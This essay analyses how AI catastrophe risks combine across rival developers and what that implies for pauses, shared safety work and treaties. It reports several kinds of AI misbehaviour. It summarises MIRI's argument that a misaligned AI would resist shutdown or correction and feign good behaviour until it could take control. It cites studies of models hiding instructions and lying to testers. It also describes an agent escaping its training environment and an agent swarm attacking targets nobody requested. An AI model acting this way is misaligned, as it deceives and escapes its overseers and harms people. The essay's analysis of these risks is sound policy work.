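### How long a mutual pause can hold

The 7% risk from a 24-month mutual pause assumes that both countries comply throughout. Gan also asks how long they would want to comply. Because computing power keeps growing, the longer the pause has lasted, the less time a follower that secretly resumes needs to overtake the paused leader. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

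In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1 from a race. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, but only 1 if the rival finds out and restarts the race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. As the time available to detect cheating shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that chance, and neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. At the assumed cost of inspection, the required spending reaches this limit in month 18.9, before the 24-month pause would end.

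If inspection cost half as much, the pause would last until month 31.8. If both countries committed to equal safety research, it would last until month 25.5, because a safer future after the pause makes cooperation more valuable. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not begin at the assumed cost.

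The payoffs in this example imply less danger than the simulation does. With the simulation's 80% risk from racing, the leader would at first rather let a cheating follower get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable. At the assumed cost of inspection, neither country has a reason to cheat between months 6.1 and 10.4, but the agreement has to last through the first six months, when cheating is still worthwhile.

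## Which rule fits which kind of catastrophe

The value of a pause in Gan's simulation depended heavily on whether the first country to finish could stop the danger from the second. In reality, that probably depends on the kind of catastrophe, since an AI that can stop a computer worm may not help against a war. Here, "restraint" means building carefully, except where the argument is about not building at all.

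### When one failure is enough

A failure at one project can become a global catastrophe by itself if it meets three conditions:

- **Escape:** the harm spreads beyond the project that caused it.
- **Speed:** it outruns everyone else's defences.
- **Permanence:** nobody can reverse it afterwards.

Most accidents fail at least one of these tests. Blomquist and colleagues note that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led first to safety improvements in the United States and only later to international standards. Other countries had time to learn from it. Blomquist and colleagues expect many problems with AI to appear locally first too, although they think advanced AI may eventually pose fast risks that ignore borders. An escaped computer worm can stay ahead of defences for days, but engineers can usually clean the infected machines.

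If a failure meets all three conditions, one reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe under both the additive and weakest-link rules. If a safe project can contain another's failure, the best-shot rule is more accurate. The table gives the total risk from two projects that each have a 10% chance of failing.

| | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| A safe project can never contain the other's failure | 19% (additive) | 10% (weakest-link) |
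| A safe project can always contain the other's failure | 1% (best-shot) | 10% (no safe project is left to help) |

Shared flaws lower the total risk if containment works less than half the time. If containment works more often than that, shared flaws raise the risk, because they disable the defenders along with the project that needs containing.

### A misaligned system that escapes control

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the strongest statement of the view that one project is enough to cause a catastrophe. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at everything. The claim assumes that the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and have something like today's understanding of AI.

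Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that an AI able to carry out long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. Developers train such systems rather than designing them, so they can reward good behaviour but cannot install a particular goal or check which one is there. The AI will therefore probably end up with a goal nobody intended. Being switched off or corrected would hinder almost any goal, and having more resources would help, so the AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take control.

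Such a failure would meet all three conditions. It would escape because people build AI to act in the world and will give it the access it needs. MIRI notes that an AI buried underground with no connections might be harmless, but it would also be useless. The failure would outrun human defences because the AI, as MIRI pictures it, would at least match a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Nobody could reverse human extinction or learn from it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

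On this view, a careful developer is hardly safer than a reckless one. MIRI thinks it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, whether a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. It compares the technology to a suicide bomb that kills its maker and everyone else at an unpredictable time. The only restraint that helps is not building it, and a cautious project that stops does nothing to stop the others.

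When each project is very likely to cause extinction, the combined risk resembles the weakest-link rule even if the projects' failures are independent. Suppose each of two projects has a 90% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is 99%, and if one project withdraws, 90% remains. If each project's chance is 10%, the total is 19%, and one withdrawal leaves 10%. The withdrawal removes 9 percentage points in both cases, but that is about a tenth of the total risk in the first case and nearly half in the second. So people who agree about how risks combine can still disagree about how much one project's restraint reduces the danger, because they disagree about how likely each project is to fail.

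The philosopher William MacAskill defends a lower estimate in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high (for example, 1% to 40%), and says he estimated it at 1% to 10% in a podcast. He favours many technical and political measures that each help a little, including some that would slow an intelligence explosion. MIRI's supporters say that today's safety work is insufficient, but MacAskill replies that this doesn't show that only a global moratorium could make a real difference.

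The condition about current techniques matters because, by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, researchers may have worked for years with weaker but still powerful AI, seen it misbehave in serious ways, and used it to do much of their safety research. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a much larger acceleration a 10% to 20% chance. Slower progress would give researchers more time to find problems and make it less likely that one system could outpace all the others.

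MIRI answers that the most important problems do not show up in weaker systems. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching tells you little about whether they would abuse great power. Similarly, an AI that behaves well when it has no chance of taking over may behave differently when it has one. Another commenter asks how MacAskill's small measures could add up to decades of delay or to an AI that does not kill everyone.

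This is a good objection to anyone who expects safety tests to settle the matter, but it does not show that the risk is above 90%. If we can learn little about a superintelligence from weaker systems, then they also give us little evidence that every attempt to align one will fail. MIRI has to rely on its theory of how training shapes goals, and someone who gives that theory even odds should put the risk well below 90%, though they could still think it far too high to accept.

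The speed condition also depends on how many powerful AIs there are. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, contrasts a world with one dominant AI, where everything depends on that AI's initial goals, with worlds where several or countless AIs compete and trade. Millidge thinks a world with many AIs is more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits how fast an AI can grow, and leading projects are only narrowly ahead. A misaligned AI would then face others of similar strength, and MIRI's comparison with human scientists would no longer apply.

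Those other AIs would protect people only if they were on people's side. Systems with the same flaw might make deals with one another that harm humanity. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also points out that the law might not allow the people controlling a defensive AI to stop a hostile one.

For a misaligned superintelligence, the weakest-link rule fits reasonably well if nearly every attempt would fail. The additive rule fits better if careful projects can do much better than careless ones. The best-shot rule applies only if well-aligned AIs are strong enough to contain a hostile one and free to do so.

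### Do rival systems fail together, and can defenders keep up?

Developers that use the same methods are likely to share some flaws. According to MIRI, the most important alignment technique in current systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people would rate highly. MIRI expects this technique to fail when people can no longer understand the AI's work well enough to judge it. If so, it would fail at roughly the same level of capability for every developer that still relied on it.

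MIRI also cites two results from 2024. Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model hid them during tests and reasoned, though not very competently, about when to lie so that its makers would release it. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview. Two developers' models therefore showed related weaknesses, but Anthropic had planted the instructions in its model, and these results do not show how often both companies' models would fail at the same time.

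That frequency determines whether the additive or the weakest-link rule applies, and researchers can estimate it by giving two developers' models the same tests. Suppose each model fails 100 tests out of 1,000. The models would share about 10 failures if their failures were independent, and all 100 if their flaws were identical. In the two-project example with a prize of 6, restraint remained the better response to a racing rival as long as the overlap was below 40%, which here means fewer than 40 shared failures.

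Such a count doesn't prove that the makers share methods. Some tests are harder than others, so two models will share more than 10 failures even if their makers have no methods in common. MIRI's objection also applies, because two models that fail separately in ordinary tests might fail together when they have a real chance to seize power.

A test of defence would give attackers and defenders comparable AI and count how many attacks succeed before anyone contains them. The result would depend heavily on how many attempts the attackers could make. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare many routes to takeover at once, only one of which has to work. If defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, and the outcomes are independent, they have about a 35% chance of stopping all ten out of ten. But if one successful defence exposes the attacker, the remaining attempts may never happen.

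A good result on a computer network would also be little evidence about biology, because software companies can patch millions of machines overnight, while a vaccine takes time to make and people have to receive it. A test between evenly matched systems wouldn't cover the situation MIRI fears most, in which one system improves so fast that nobody else has anything comparable.

### Weaker links and better shots

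Few real dangers follow one of the pure rules. *Transnational Public Goods* describes weakest-link and best-shot goods as uncommon among international problems and sets out milder versions of both. Under a *weaker-link* rule, the smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones still help. Pest control works this way, because a farmer who does more than the neighbours gets some extra benefit. Under a *better-shot* rule, the largest contribution matters most, but smaller ones are useful too. For example, the world gained from having two polio vaccines, although one was better.

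Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyse a formula that covers the whole range. With equal weights, it is

X = [(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ) ÷ n]^(1/r)

As before, xᵢ is the care that project i takes and X is everyone's protection. The number r can be anything except 0. When r is 1, X is the average level of care. As r falls towards minus infinity, X approaches the lowest level of care, and as r rises towards infinity, X approaches the highest. Values of r below 1 give weaker-link rules, and values above 1 give better-shot rules.

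Suppose a careful project has a care level of 0.9 and a careless one has 0.3. When r is −1, the formula averages 1/0.9 and 1/0.3 to get 2.22, and X is 1/2.22, or 0.45. The last two columns show how much X rises if one project increases its care by 0.1.

| r | Rule | Protection | Gain if the careless project improves | Gain if the careful project improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | Weakest-link | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
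| −1 | Weaker-link | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Average | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Better-shot | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Infinity | Best-shot | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Even under some weaker-link rules, one project can remove all protection. When r is negative, a project that takes no care brings X to zero, however careful the others are. When r is between 0 and 1, some protection survives. For example, if r is 0.5 and the careless project's level falls from 0.3 to 0, X is about 0.23.

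The formula shows whose care matters most, but not how many projects the world can safely have. Five equally careful projects have the same average care as one, but if each has an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 41%.

A small departure from the weakest-link rule can change how people behave. Under the pure rule, Hirshleifer's islanders could settle at many different heights, and he hoped they would choose the best. Cornes and Hartley prove that a weaker-link rule has only one equilibrium, so players do not have to coordinate. But as the rule gets closer to the pure weakest link, that equilibrium usually approaches one of the worse outcomes the islanders could have settled on. A rule close enough to best-shot has exactly the same equilibria as the best-shot rule, in which one player provides everything.

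A weaker-link rule can also produce a game of chicken instead of a stag hunt. In an example from *Transnational Public Goods*, contributing costs 2, and each player receives 3 if one contributes or 4 if both do. A lone contributor therefore gains 1 while the other player gains 3. Each gains 2 if both contribute and nothing if neither does, so each does best when only the other contributes. None of these models includes a race, and a developer who might lose the lead would probably contribute less than they predict.

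### A capability that is stolen or released

A company can carefully build an AI with dangerous capabilities and still endanger everyone if a thief copies it or the company publishes it for anyone to download. Nobody can then recall the copies. Whether a single leak is enough to cause a catastrophe depends mainly on how well people can defend against the leaked AI.

The weakest-link rule fits well at the moment of a leak. A thief needs only one badly protected copy to get the capability, and a single developer can make it available to everyone by publishing a model. If a second developer publishes an equally capable model a month later, that adds little risk.

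Once a model has been stolen, the risk is closer to additive, because each person who can use it might do harm with it. If each of 50 users has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 40%. With 500 users, it is over 99%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that thieves need skill to run and improve a stolen model, which limits the number of users, but that AI may supply some of that expertise.

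Defenders have an advantage against a thief that they may not have against a runaway superintelligence, because the developer had the capability first and could use the time before the theft to find and fix the weaknesses the model would expose. Protection is then a weaker-link problem. *Transnational Public Goods* gives the example of virus protection on a computer network, where each user's precautions help but the least protected machines matter most.

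Repair is harder when the threat is a disease. An outbreak can start anywhere and cross borders, which is why Blomquist and colleagues treat disease surveillance as a weakest-link problem. A stolen model that helped its users make a dangerous pathogen could therefore be enough to cause a global catastrophe, while one that attacked software might not be. The danger would be smaller if the model needed so much computing power that only a few organisations could run it, because governments could watch those organisations more easily.

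### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any project suffering an accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the danger of a gradual takeover, in which every AI does what its user wants. Competition pushes people to hand over one decision after another to AIs, until governments, companies and markets no longer respond to people.

The additive rule fits this case best because the risk depends on the total amount of power that people hand over. A single reckless company is not enough to cause the catastrophe. If one company holds back, the total may fall by less than its market share suggests. Suppose ten equal companies are automating their decisions and one refuses. If four-fifths of its business moves to the other nine, the total amount of automated decision-making falls by 2% instead of 10%.

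A single safe AI offers little protection here, since the AIs are already following instructions. It might help people understand what was happening or negotiate limits, but the people would still have to agree to those limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that laws, institutions and customs take time to change. A race leaves less time for these changes and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

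Another danger has a threshold. Rapid advances in AI might cause one disruption after another, each leaving society less able to cope with the next, until its systems collapse together. Suppose society can absorb 10 units of disruption and four projects have already caused 2 units each. A fifth project that causes 3 more will cause a collapse, although society could have absorbed those 3 units on their own. In such a case, one project may look decisive even though the others used up most of the margin.

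The verdict would change if one supplier's AI made most of the important decisions, because that supplier's choices would then account for most of the total. It also depends on how long people can reverse course. MIRI warns that shutting AI down will become more expensive and difficult as the economy comes to depend on it, so people who could easily take back a few decisions may be unable to reverse many of them together.

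### War set off by the race

A race can also lead to war before anyone builds a dangerous AI. If a government believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage, it has a reason to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such an attack is most likely when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination.

Careful engineering does little to prevent rivals from launching a preventive attack. A project with excellent safety practices may frighten its rivals more than a reckless one if it is closer to success. The danger depends on how large an advantage the rivals expect the leader to have, which none of the standard rules measures. Suppose the leader's capability would be 10 and the follower's 7. If only the leader slows down and reaches 8, the gap shrinks from 3 to 1, but if only the follower slows down and reaches 5, the gap grows to 5. So the leader's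 restraint makes a preventive attack less tempting, while the follower's may make it more tempting.

Weaker military AI could also upset the nuclear balance, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways this might happen:

- Autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing the line into nuclear war, and could attack nuclear weapons or the systems that command them.
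- AI could help a state to locate its enemy's missiles and submarines. Even a mistaken belief that it had done so might lead the enemy to put its forces on a hair trigger.
- Commanders who rely on AI could have less time to notice errors or to use a hotline. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that language models had worrying tendencies to escalate, although a more reliable AI might make better decisions than people do.

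One state that deploys such systems can alarm all its adversaries, so this danger resembles the weakest-link rule, as in the RAND model of two countries. But the number of states matters too, because two nuclear rivals form only one pair that could go to war, while five form ten. A nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in the race, and nobody could undo it.

The danger would be lower if each side could be sure that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, or could check what its rival's AI was for.

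### Several dangers at once

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these cases to argue against racing to build AGI. They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and list five such risks: takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse of an obedient one, preventive war, collapse from accumulated disruptions, and gradual takeover. Each depends on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one risk still has to take the others seriously. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first, although aligned AI might help with the rest.

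If each of the five has an independent 5% chance of happening, the total risk is 23%, and perfect alignment lowers it only to 19%. These figures are illustrative, and the risks may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that evidence against a misaligned takeover could raise the estimated probability of misuse, perhaps because an AI that obeys its owner is a better tool for a dictator. If no two of the five could happen together, the total would be 25%.

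They add that the dangers do not end with the first AGI. The first system may be safe but a more powerful successor dangerous, and a government that prevents misuse for ten years can still fail later. A 1% risk each year amounts to a 26% risk over thirty years. This continuing risk undermines the winner-only rule, unless the first project uses its lead to remove the later dangers. It also means that no single rule covers AI as a whole. One reckless laboratory might be enough to cause one kind of catastrophe, while many careful laboratories might gradually cause another kind together.

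Blomquist and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about safety work, which they sort by Hirshleifer's rules. They classify shared standards for assessing AI as an aggregate effort, like phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals, because developers can move to wherever rules are loosest unless most countries take part. Basic safety and monitoring are a weakest-link task, needed in every country that develops or uses AI. Research breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove that a system will behave as intended, are a best-shot task, so it makes sense to concentrate money and talent on them.

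One recommendation is to combine the weakest-link, best-shot and additive approaches, and some safety work does need more than one. For example, a single laboratory can discover a method that would make every AI safer, but the method protects the world from a careless project only if that project adopts it.

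## What each rule implies for pauses, safety sharing and treaties

A developer that fears a catastrophe can exercise restraint (pause work on more capable AI for a time), keep building and share what it learns about safety, or press for an agreement that also binds its rivals. Developers who decline to pause often argue that others would carry on, so the danger would remain and the careful developer would lose influence over what happens next.

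### The case against pausing alone

The argument has three premises:

- Rivals will continue whatever the developer does.
- The global risk will therefore not fall.
- The developer will lose influence that it could have used to make the others safer.

Roussel and colleagues report a version of this argument that applies to states. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment.

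Companies reason in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. It argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

No combination rule can predict whether rivals will continue if one firm pauses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that they will when the firms see little danger, but not when they see a great deal. When the firms see great danger, one that pauses alone can benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, and the paper uses this to put an upper limit on the chance of disaster in any equilibrium of its model. There are signs that real rivals might respond. After Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of several competing companies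 voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

A pause may lower the risk even if rivals are certain to continue. The table covers five projects that each have a 10% chance of failing, where some withdraw and the rest carry on as before. The additive column assumes independent failures. The weakest-link column assumes the projects all share the same flaws. The best-shot column assumes independent failures and perfect protection, so one success saves everyone.

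| Projects that withdraw | Additive | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 10% | 0.001% |
| One | 34% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Three | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| Four | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All five | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So the claim that a single pause will not reduce the risk depends on the weakest-link rule, or on the winner-only rule with equally dangerous projects, which gives the same figures. The claim is false under the additive rule, where a single pause lowers the risk by nearly 7 percentage points. It understates the effect under the best-shot rule, where a pause raises the risk by removing a possible protector.

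Under the weakest-link rule, the argument that pausing would achieve nothing also holds only for some developers. If one project is more dangerous than all the others, its pause is the one that reduces the risk. A developer who makes the argument must believe that some rival is at least as dangerous and would fail in the same circumstances. Few companies say that their own project might be the most dangerous.

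### How much risk one developer adds

Companies that make this argument measure their own marginal risk. Critics reply that only three to ten companies build the most advanced AI, depending on how one counts, so one company's contribution should be at least about a tenth of the total risk.

That is roughly right when the total is small. Five independent projects with a 1% risk each create a total risk of 4.9%, and one withdrawal removes about a fifth of it. It is inaccurate when the disaster is *overdetermined*, meaning that several developers would each cause it without the others. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building superintelligence, and whoever builds it first has a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is then 89%. It falls to 86% if one developer leaves and to 72% if two leave. The first departure removes 2.9 percentage points, about a thirtieth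 of the total.

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 points. But these amounts add up to less than 9 points out of 89, so nobody takes responsibility for the rest. One way to divide the whole risk is to average each developer's contribution over all the orders in which the three could have entered the race. A developer adds 72 points if it comes first, 14 if it comes second and 2.9 if it comes third, for an average of 30, or a third of the total.

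A developer choosing alone, with its rivals' behaviour fixed, should look at the 2.9 points, while governments deciding how much effort to spend on an agreement should look at the 89, because three withdrawals together would remove that much risk. At such odds the developers also have little to gain from building, so their problem is mostly trust, as in a stag hunt. A tiny marginal risk is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement.

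If the projects share flaws, each developer's marginal risk is smaller still, and the same distinction applies.

OpenAI uses marginal reasoning in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous systems. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This makes sense if the rival's release has already made a capability available to everyone, since a second release then adds little risk, but it makes less sense if each system can fail in its own way.

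Suppose five independent developers each run a 2% risk with full safeguards and a 10% risk without them. With full safeguards everywhere, the total risk is 9.6%. If one developer drops its safeguards, the total rises to 17%. If the other four follow one by one, it reaches 41%. The first developer to drop its safeguards adds 7.4 percentage points, but the last adds only 5.2, because by then a catastrophe is more likely anyway. A test of added risk therefore becomes easier to pass each time a developer drops its safeguards. OpenAI's condition would prevent this sequence only if an increase of about 5 points counted as meaningful and the other developers held themselves to the same condition.

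### Whether a careful leader makes its rivals safer

Amodei gives the fullest account of the influence that a careful company might lose by stopping. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but also to some extent for others.

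Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but doubts that it justifies the strategy. A company that races to superintelligence to set a good example also encourages others to race, and it could set much the same example from second place. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate. If so, copying it would not help enough.

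The five-project example shows roughly how much influence a company needs over its rivals under the additive rule. If one project withdraws and the other four carry on at 10% each, the total risk is 34%. If the project stays and builds carefully, with a 2% risk of its own, the total is lower than that only if it brings each rival's risk below about 9.5%, which is a modest improvement. If its own risk is 10%, it has to bring each rival's below 7.6%. And if its presence makes its rivals hurry, so that their risk rises to 11% each, the total is 39% even if its own risk is only 2%.

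Under the weakest-link rule, a careful company's own safety doesn't lower the global risk, so it can help only by influencing the least careful project. A leading American laboratory may change its practices because it is losing recruits to Anthropic, but a secret state programme that never competes for those recruits probably won't. Under the best-shot rule, influence matters less than being able to build a protective AI, and a company that stops developing AI loses that ability whether or not others also stop.

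The claims that rivals will ignore a pause and that they will imitate good practice are in some tension, but they can both be true if the practices take little time or money. A rival might refuse to slow down because it could lose the lead, yet still adopt a better safety test. The influence argument is therefore stronger for staying in the race with precautions of this kind than for expecting rivals to match more demanding ones.

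### Which rule the developers' proposals assume

Amodei published a three-step plan in September 2026. In the first step, the only one Anthropic committed itself to, outside evaluators get ongoing access much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

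The plan relies on more than one rule. An agreement limited to democracies can reduce the danger if each project adds its own share, or if the danger depends on the leading projects and they are all in those countries. It could not do so if the danger for everyone depended on the least careful project anywhere. Yet Amodei also writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", which treats who finishes first as decisive. These views are compatible if the democracies have a long enough lead, since they can then slow down together and still finish first.

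Amodei describes a recent incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked it to attack. He warns against treating this as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If these incidents reflect flaws that the projects share, a pause by one company removes less danger than the additive rule suggests, and a remedy found by one company may help them all.

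In November Anthropic added two voluntary delays. It postponed a large training run by six weeks and agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if it applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress, delaying fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The legal minimum wait that Amodei recommends, 60 to 90 days, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Anthropic's voluntary steps alone would cause only a short delay. Lifland still values the waiting period as practice for a longer one.

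On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, instead proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want every leading laboratory to commit to giving up superintelligence if the alternative is losing human control.

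A limit on capability restricts the leading developer but lets followers catch up, so it suits a danger that comes from the most capable AI in existence, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would do less to prevent harm from a weaker system stolen from a careless developer. The proposal's appeal to every laboratory fits the weakest-link rule, under which a single exception would defeat the arrangement, but the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. That gap is less serious under the additive rule, because each laboratory that complied would still remove some danger.

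OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious laboratories would fall behind, but it has also paused alone. In September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". A pause like this is reasonable under the additive rule, since the escaped agent was a danger whatever OpenAI's rivals were doing. It is also much shorter than a moratorium, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would accept losing the lead permanently.

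### When sharing safety work helps

A developer that keeps building can publish its safety methods, which usually means giving up less than it would by pausing. In Gan's simulation, sharing helped far more when the leader was also slowing down, because the leader then had more to share. How much sharing helps also depends on the rule.

Suppose a published method halves the risk of any project that uses it, from 10% to 5%. Under the additive rule, the total risk from five independent projects falls from 41% to 31% if three adopt the method, and to 23% if all five do. Under the weakest-link rule, the risk stays at 10% until the last project adopts it, so reducing the risk depends on persuading or helping every remaining project to do so.

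A shared method can also give every project the same flaw. If there is a 2% chance that the method fails in all five projects at once, the additive risk after everyone has adopted it is 24%, still well below the original 41%. Under the best-shot rule, though, the shared method raises the risk from 0.001% to about 2%, because all five projects were very unlikely to fail together before they adopted it. People who count on one project to rescue the others therefore have a reason to want several different approaches to safety, even if each is a little worse than the best one.

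Reports of accidents and near misses carry less of this danger, since a developer can learn from another's failure without copying its design.

### An agreement that needs everyone

Agreements also have to suit the rule by which the risks combine. In the five-project table, an agreement that persuades three projects to withdraw more than halves the additive risk, leaves the weakest-link risk unchanged, and raises the best-shot risk to 1%.

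Under the weakest-link rule, every dangerous project has to take part. The eradication of smallpox shows that an effort requiring everyone can succeed. As long as the virus was spreading in one country, it could return to any other, so every country had to keep guarding against it. The World Health Organization coordinated the campaign, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supplied vaccine to poorer countries during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

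An AI agreement on this pattern would take effect only when every dangerous project had joined. Under the weakest-link rule, a project that restrains itself alone takes a loss and gains no safety. If no project has to slow down until inspectors confirm that all are ready to, none has to risk slowing down alone at the start. Projects could still cheat later, and this problem is worse when they can hide their progress.

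The agreement might also have to include a payment to the most reluctant project. In the earlier example of unequal rivals, restraint cost a cautious project 6 and a more eager one 12, so under the weakest-link rule both raced and each got −10. If the cautious project pays the eager one 3 to restrain itself, the eager one gets 3, compared with 2 from racing alone. The cautious one gets −3, which is worse than the 0 it would have had with an equally cautious rival but better than −10.

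Payments, however, give projects a reason to bargain. If ten projects all have to join, each can hold out for more money, and a project can profit by looking reckless. Giving a careless project money or computing power could also make it more dangerous, so safety engineers and security equipment would be better. Smallpox eradication posed neither problem to the same degree, because no country expected to gain anything by keeping the disease.

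Critics of Amodei's plan emphasize universal participation. *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that one group of countries cannot govern such large risks alone. It calls for a United Nations process on checking compliance, a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks, and a body with wider legitimacy that can restrict the most dangerous systems. The objection is strong if one outsider can cause a catastrophe that nobody else can stop. If risks add up across projects, a coalition of democracies is a useful start.

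A universal halt would have drawbacks too. It would delay the benefits of AI, end the American lead, and give inspectors access to information that companies and armies want to keep secret.

### An agreement that can start with a few

Under the additive rule, each new member of an agreement lowers the risk, so a partial agreement is worth having. However, outsiders benefit from the lower risk without helping to reduce it.

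Air pollution is the usual example. In 1985 a group of European countries signed the Helsinki Protocol, which required them to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. *Transnational Public Goods*, by the economists Daniel Arce and Todd Sandler, reports that most signatories had already reached the target or were close to it when they adopted the treaty. On average, signatories had made two-thirds of the required cut before the treaty was drafted. The treaty mostly required cuts that its members would have made anyway. The United Kingdom, whose circumstances were quite different, did not sign.

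Arce and Sandler connect this with the economist Scott Barrett's finding that countries are most likely to agree on treaties that achieve little. The five-project example shows why. Each project has an independent 10% risk and loses 100 in a catastrophe. Members of a coalition withdraw whenever doing so benefits them as a group. The coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining it.

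| Cost of withdrawing | Members of the stable coalition | Risk that remains | Gain to each member | Gain to each if all five withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 27% | 1.9 | 29 |
| 20 | 3 | 19% | 2.0 | 21 |
| 30 | 4 | 10% | 1.0 | 11 |
| 35 | 5 | 0% | 6.0 | 6 |

When a project loses 12 by withdrawing, two members are enough to make the coalition worthwhile, because together they cut the risk by 14 points, which is worth 14 to each of them. A third project would lose 12 by withdrawing and gain only 8 from the further cut in risk, so it stays outside and still benefits from the 14-point cut. All five take part only when each loses so much by withdrawing that the coalition would collapse if any one of them left, and in that case they gain little from it.

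A penalty for outsiders can change this. In the first row, a penalty of 4 makes it worthwhile for the third project to join, then the fourth and the fifth, because each project that joins removes more risk than the one before. Once all five have joined, the risk is zero. Without the penalty, even a coalition of all five would break up, because the last member would save 12 by leaving and add only 10 points of risk.

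The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used such a penalty by restricting trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Its first members also included the main producers and users. For AI, the obvious equivalent is access to advanced chips. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping US controls on chip exports. If those controls applied to China whether or not it joined an agreement, they might slow it down but would give it no reason to join, because joining would not remove them.

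The example also leaves out the customers and military advantages that outsiders would win from members. These gains make staying out more attractive, so the penalty would have to be larger.

### An agreement to back one project

Under the best-shot rule, one capable and careful project is enough, and the others need only support it or avoid interfering with it. In 2022, for example, NASA tested an asteroid defence by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which shortened its orbit around a larger one. The asteroid was no threat to Earth, but the method could one day protect every country, and NASA did not need a worldwide treaty to try it.

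Arce and Sandler show why countries may still need to coordinate. In one of their games, two countries would each rather leave the work to the other. If they cannot agree on who should act and each decides at random, each acts half the time, and a quarter of the time neither does. An institution could prevent this by naming one country to act.

It could also arrange for the other to help. In their example of a better-shot good, a country that contributes two units alone gets a net payoff of 3, while the other gets 7. If the second country adds one unit, its payoff stays at 7 and the first country's rises to 5. If a fair coin toss decided which country took on the larger task, each would then have an expected payoff of 6. For AI, the smaller contribution might be independent testing or research on a second approach to safety, which would also guard against a flaw in the main project.

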